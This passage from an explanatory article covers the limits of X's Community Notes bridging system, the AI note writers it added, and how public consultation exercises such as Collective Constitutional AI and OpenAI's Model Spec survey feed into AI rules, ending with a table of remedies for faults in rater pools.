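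A single line may also be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. A note citing a health agency might please people who trust the agency and annoy people who don't, whatever their politics. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a system with one line can't separate unhelpful notes from notes that divide people in a way it doesn't measure.

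Small language communities have too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek Community Notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. Of the languages examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate.

The incentives could also reduce the disagreement that bridging relies on. New contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may encourage them to go along with the expected majority.

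In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, an analysis since updated to June 2026, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) found that only about 10% of notes were published and that the share was falling. The busiest 1% of contributors had written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024. Newer contributors were giving up sooner, and having a first note published had no clear effect on whether they continued.

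Reaching agreement also takes time. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that a post's first helpful note typically took 15.3 hours to appear, long enough for many posts to have spread widely. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes took much longer.

Those figures on speed predate AI note writers, which X began allowing in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that the number of helpful notes a day has since risen by 86%. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, while using 22% of the ratings. People still decide which notes appear. But the AI learns from past ratings which notes are likely to be approved, so the busiest raters' tastes may now influence which notes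 get written as well as which get published.

Bridging could help with preference data on contested subjects, where a developer wants answers that both sides accept. It requires many people to rate the same answers. Most preference datasets don't have this overlap, but in Community Alignment at least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Bridging is less useful for matters of taste, such as tone, where people don't need to agree. Searching for agreement there could reward bland answers, as a Borda count can.

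### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also consult the public about the principles a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support in every group, a form of bridging.

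The public's rules shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's own but emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Anthropic trained a small research model on each set of rules. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in a standard test. The exercise affected Anthropic's products much less, with the company adding one principle from it for Claude 3, about respecting disability rights.

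In a 2025 survey, OpenAI asked participants from various countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a set of rules the company had already written. Where the two disagreed, OpenAI changed the document only if it found the disagreement persuasive.

Both exercises reached people who would never have applied to be raters, and both published their results, so outsiders can compare what the public wanted with what the companies did. But a sample of a thousand people includes too few members of small minorities to show much about their views, and the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. To give them authority, a company would have to say in advance which decisions it would accept.

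### Which remedy for which fault

| Fault | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A group is missing from the pool | Recruit from it, with quotas or random invitations | Whether the recruits resemble the rest of the group in attitudes and habits |
| A group is present but too small | Post-stratification | The effective number of raters, and whether any weight is extreme |
| A few people supply most of the ratings | A cap on ratings per person, set before collection | Whether enough raters remain for specialist subjects |
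| All the answers on offer are alike | Answers written to differ in their values | Whether the differences are relevant to the question |
| Unhappy users click more often than happy ones | Ratings from a random sample of conversations | If that is impossible, how far a statistical correction depends on its assumptions |
| Groups want different kinds of answer | A setting that users control, then separate models | What personal data the company has to hold |
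| One side outvotes the other on a contested claim | Bridging | Whether both sides supply enough ratings, and whether people divide in more than one way |
| Raters can't judge whether an answer is correct | Qualified raters | Whether their tastes are also deciding questions of tone |
| The public has no say in the rules | A representative public exercise | Whether the company has committed itself to act on the result |
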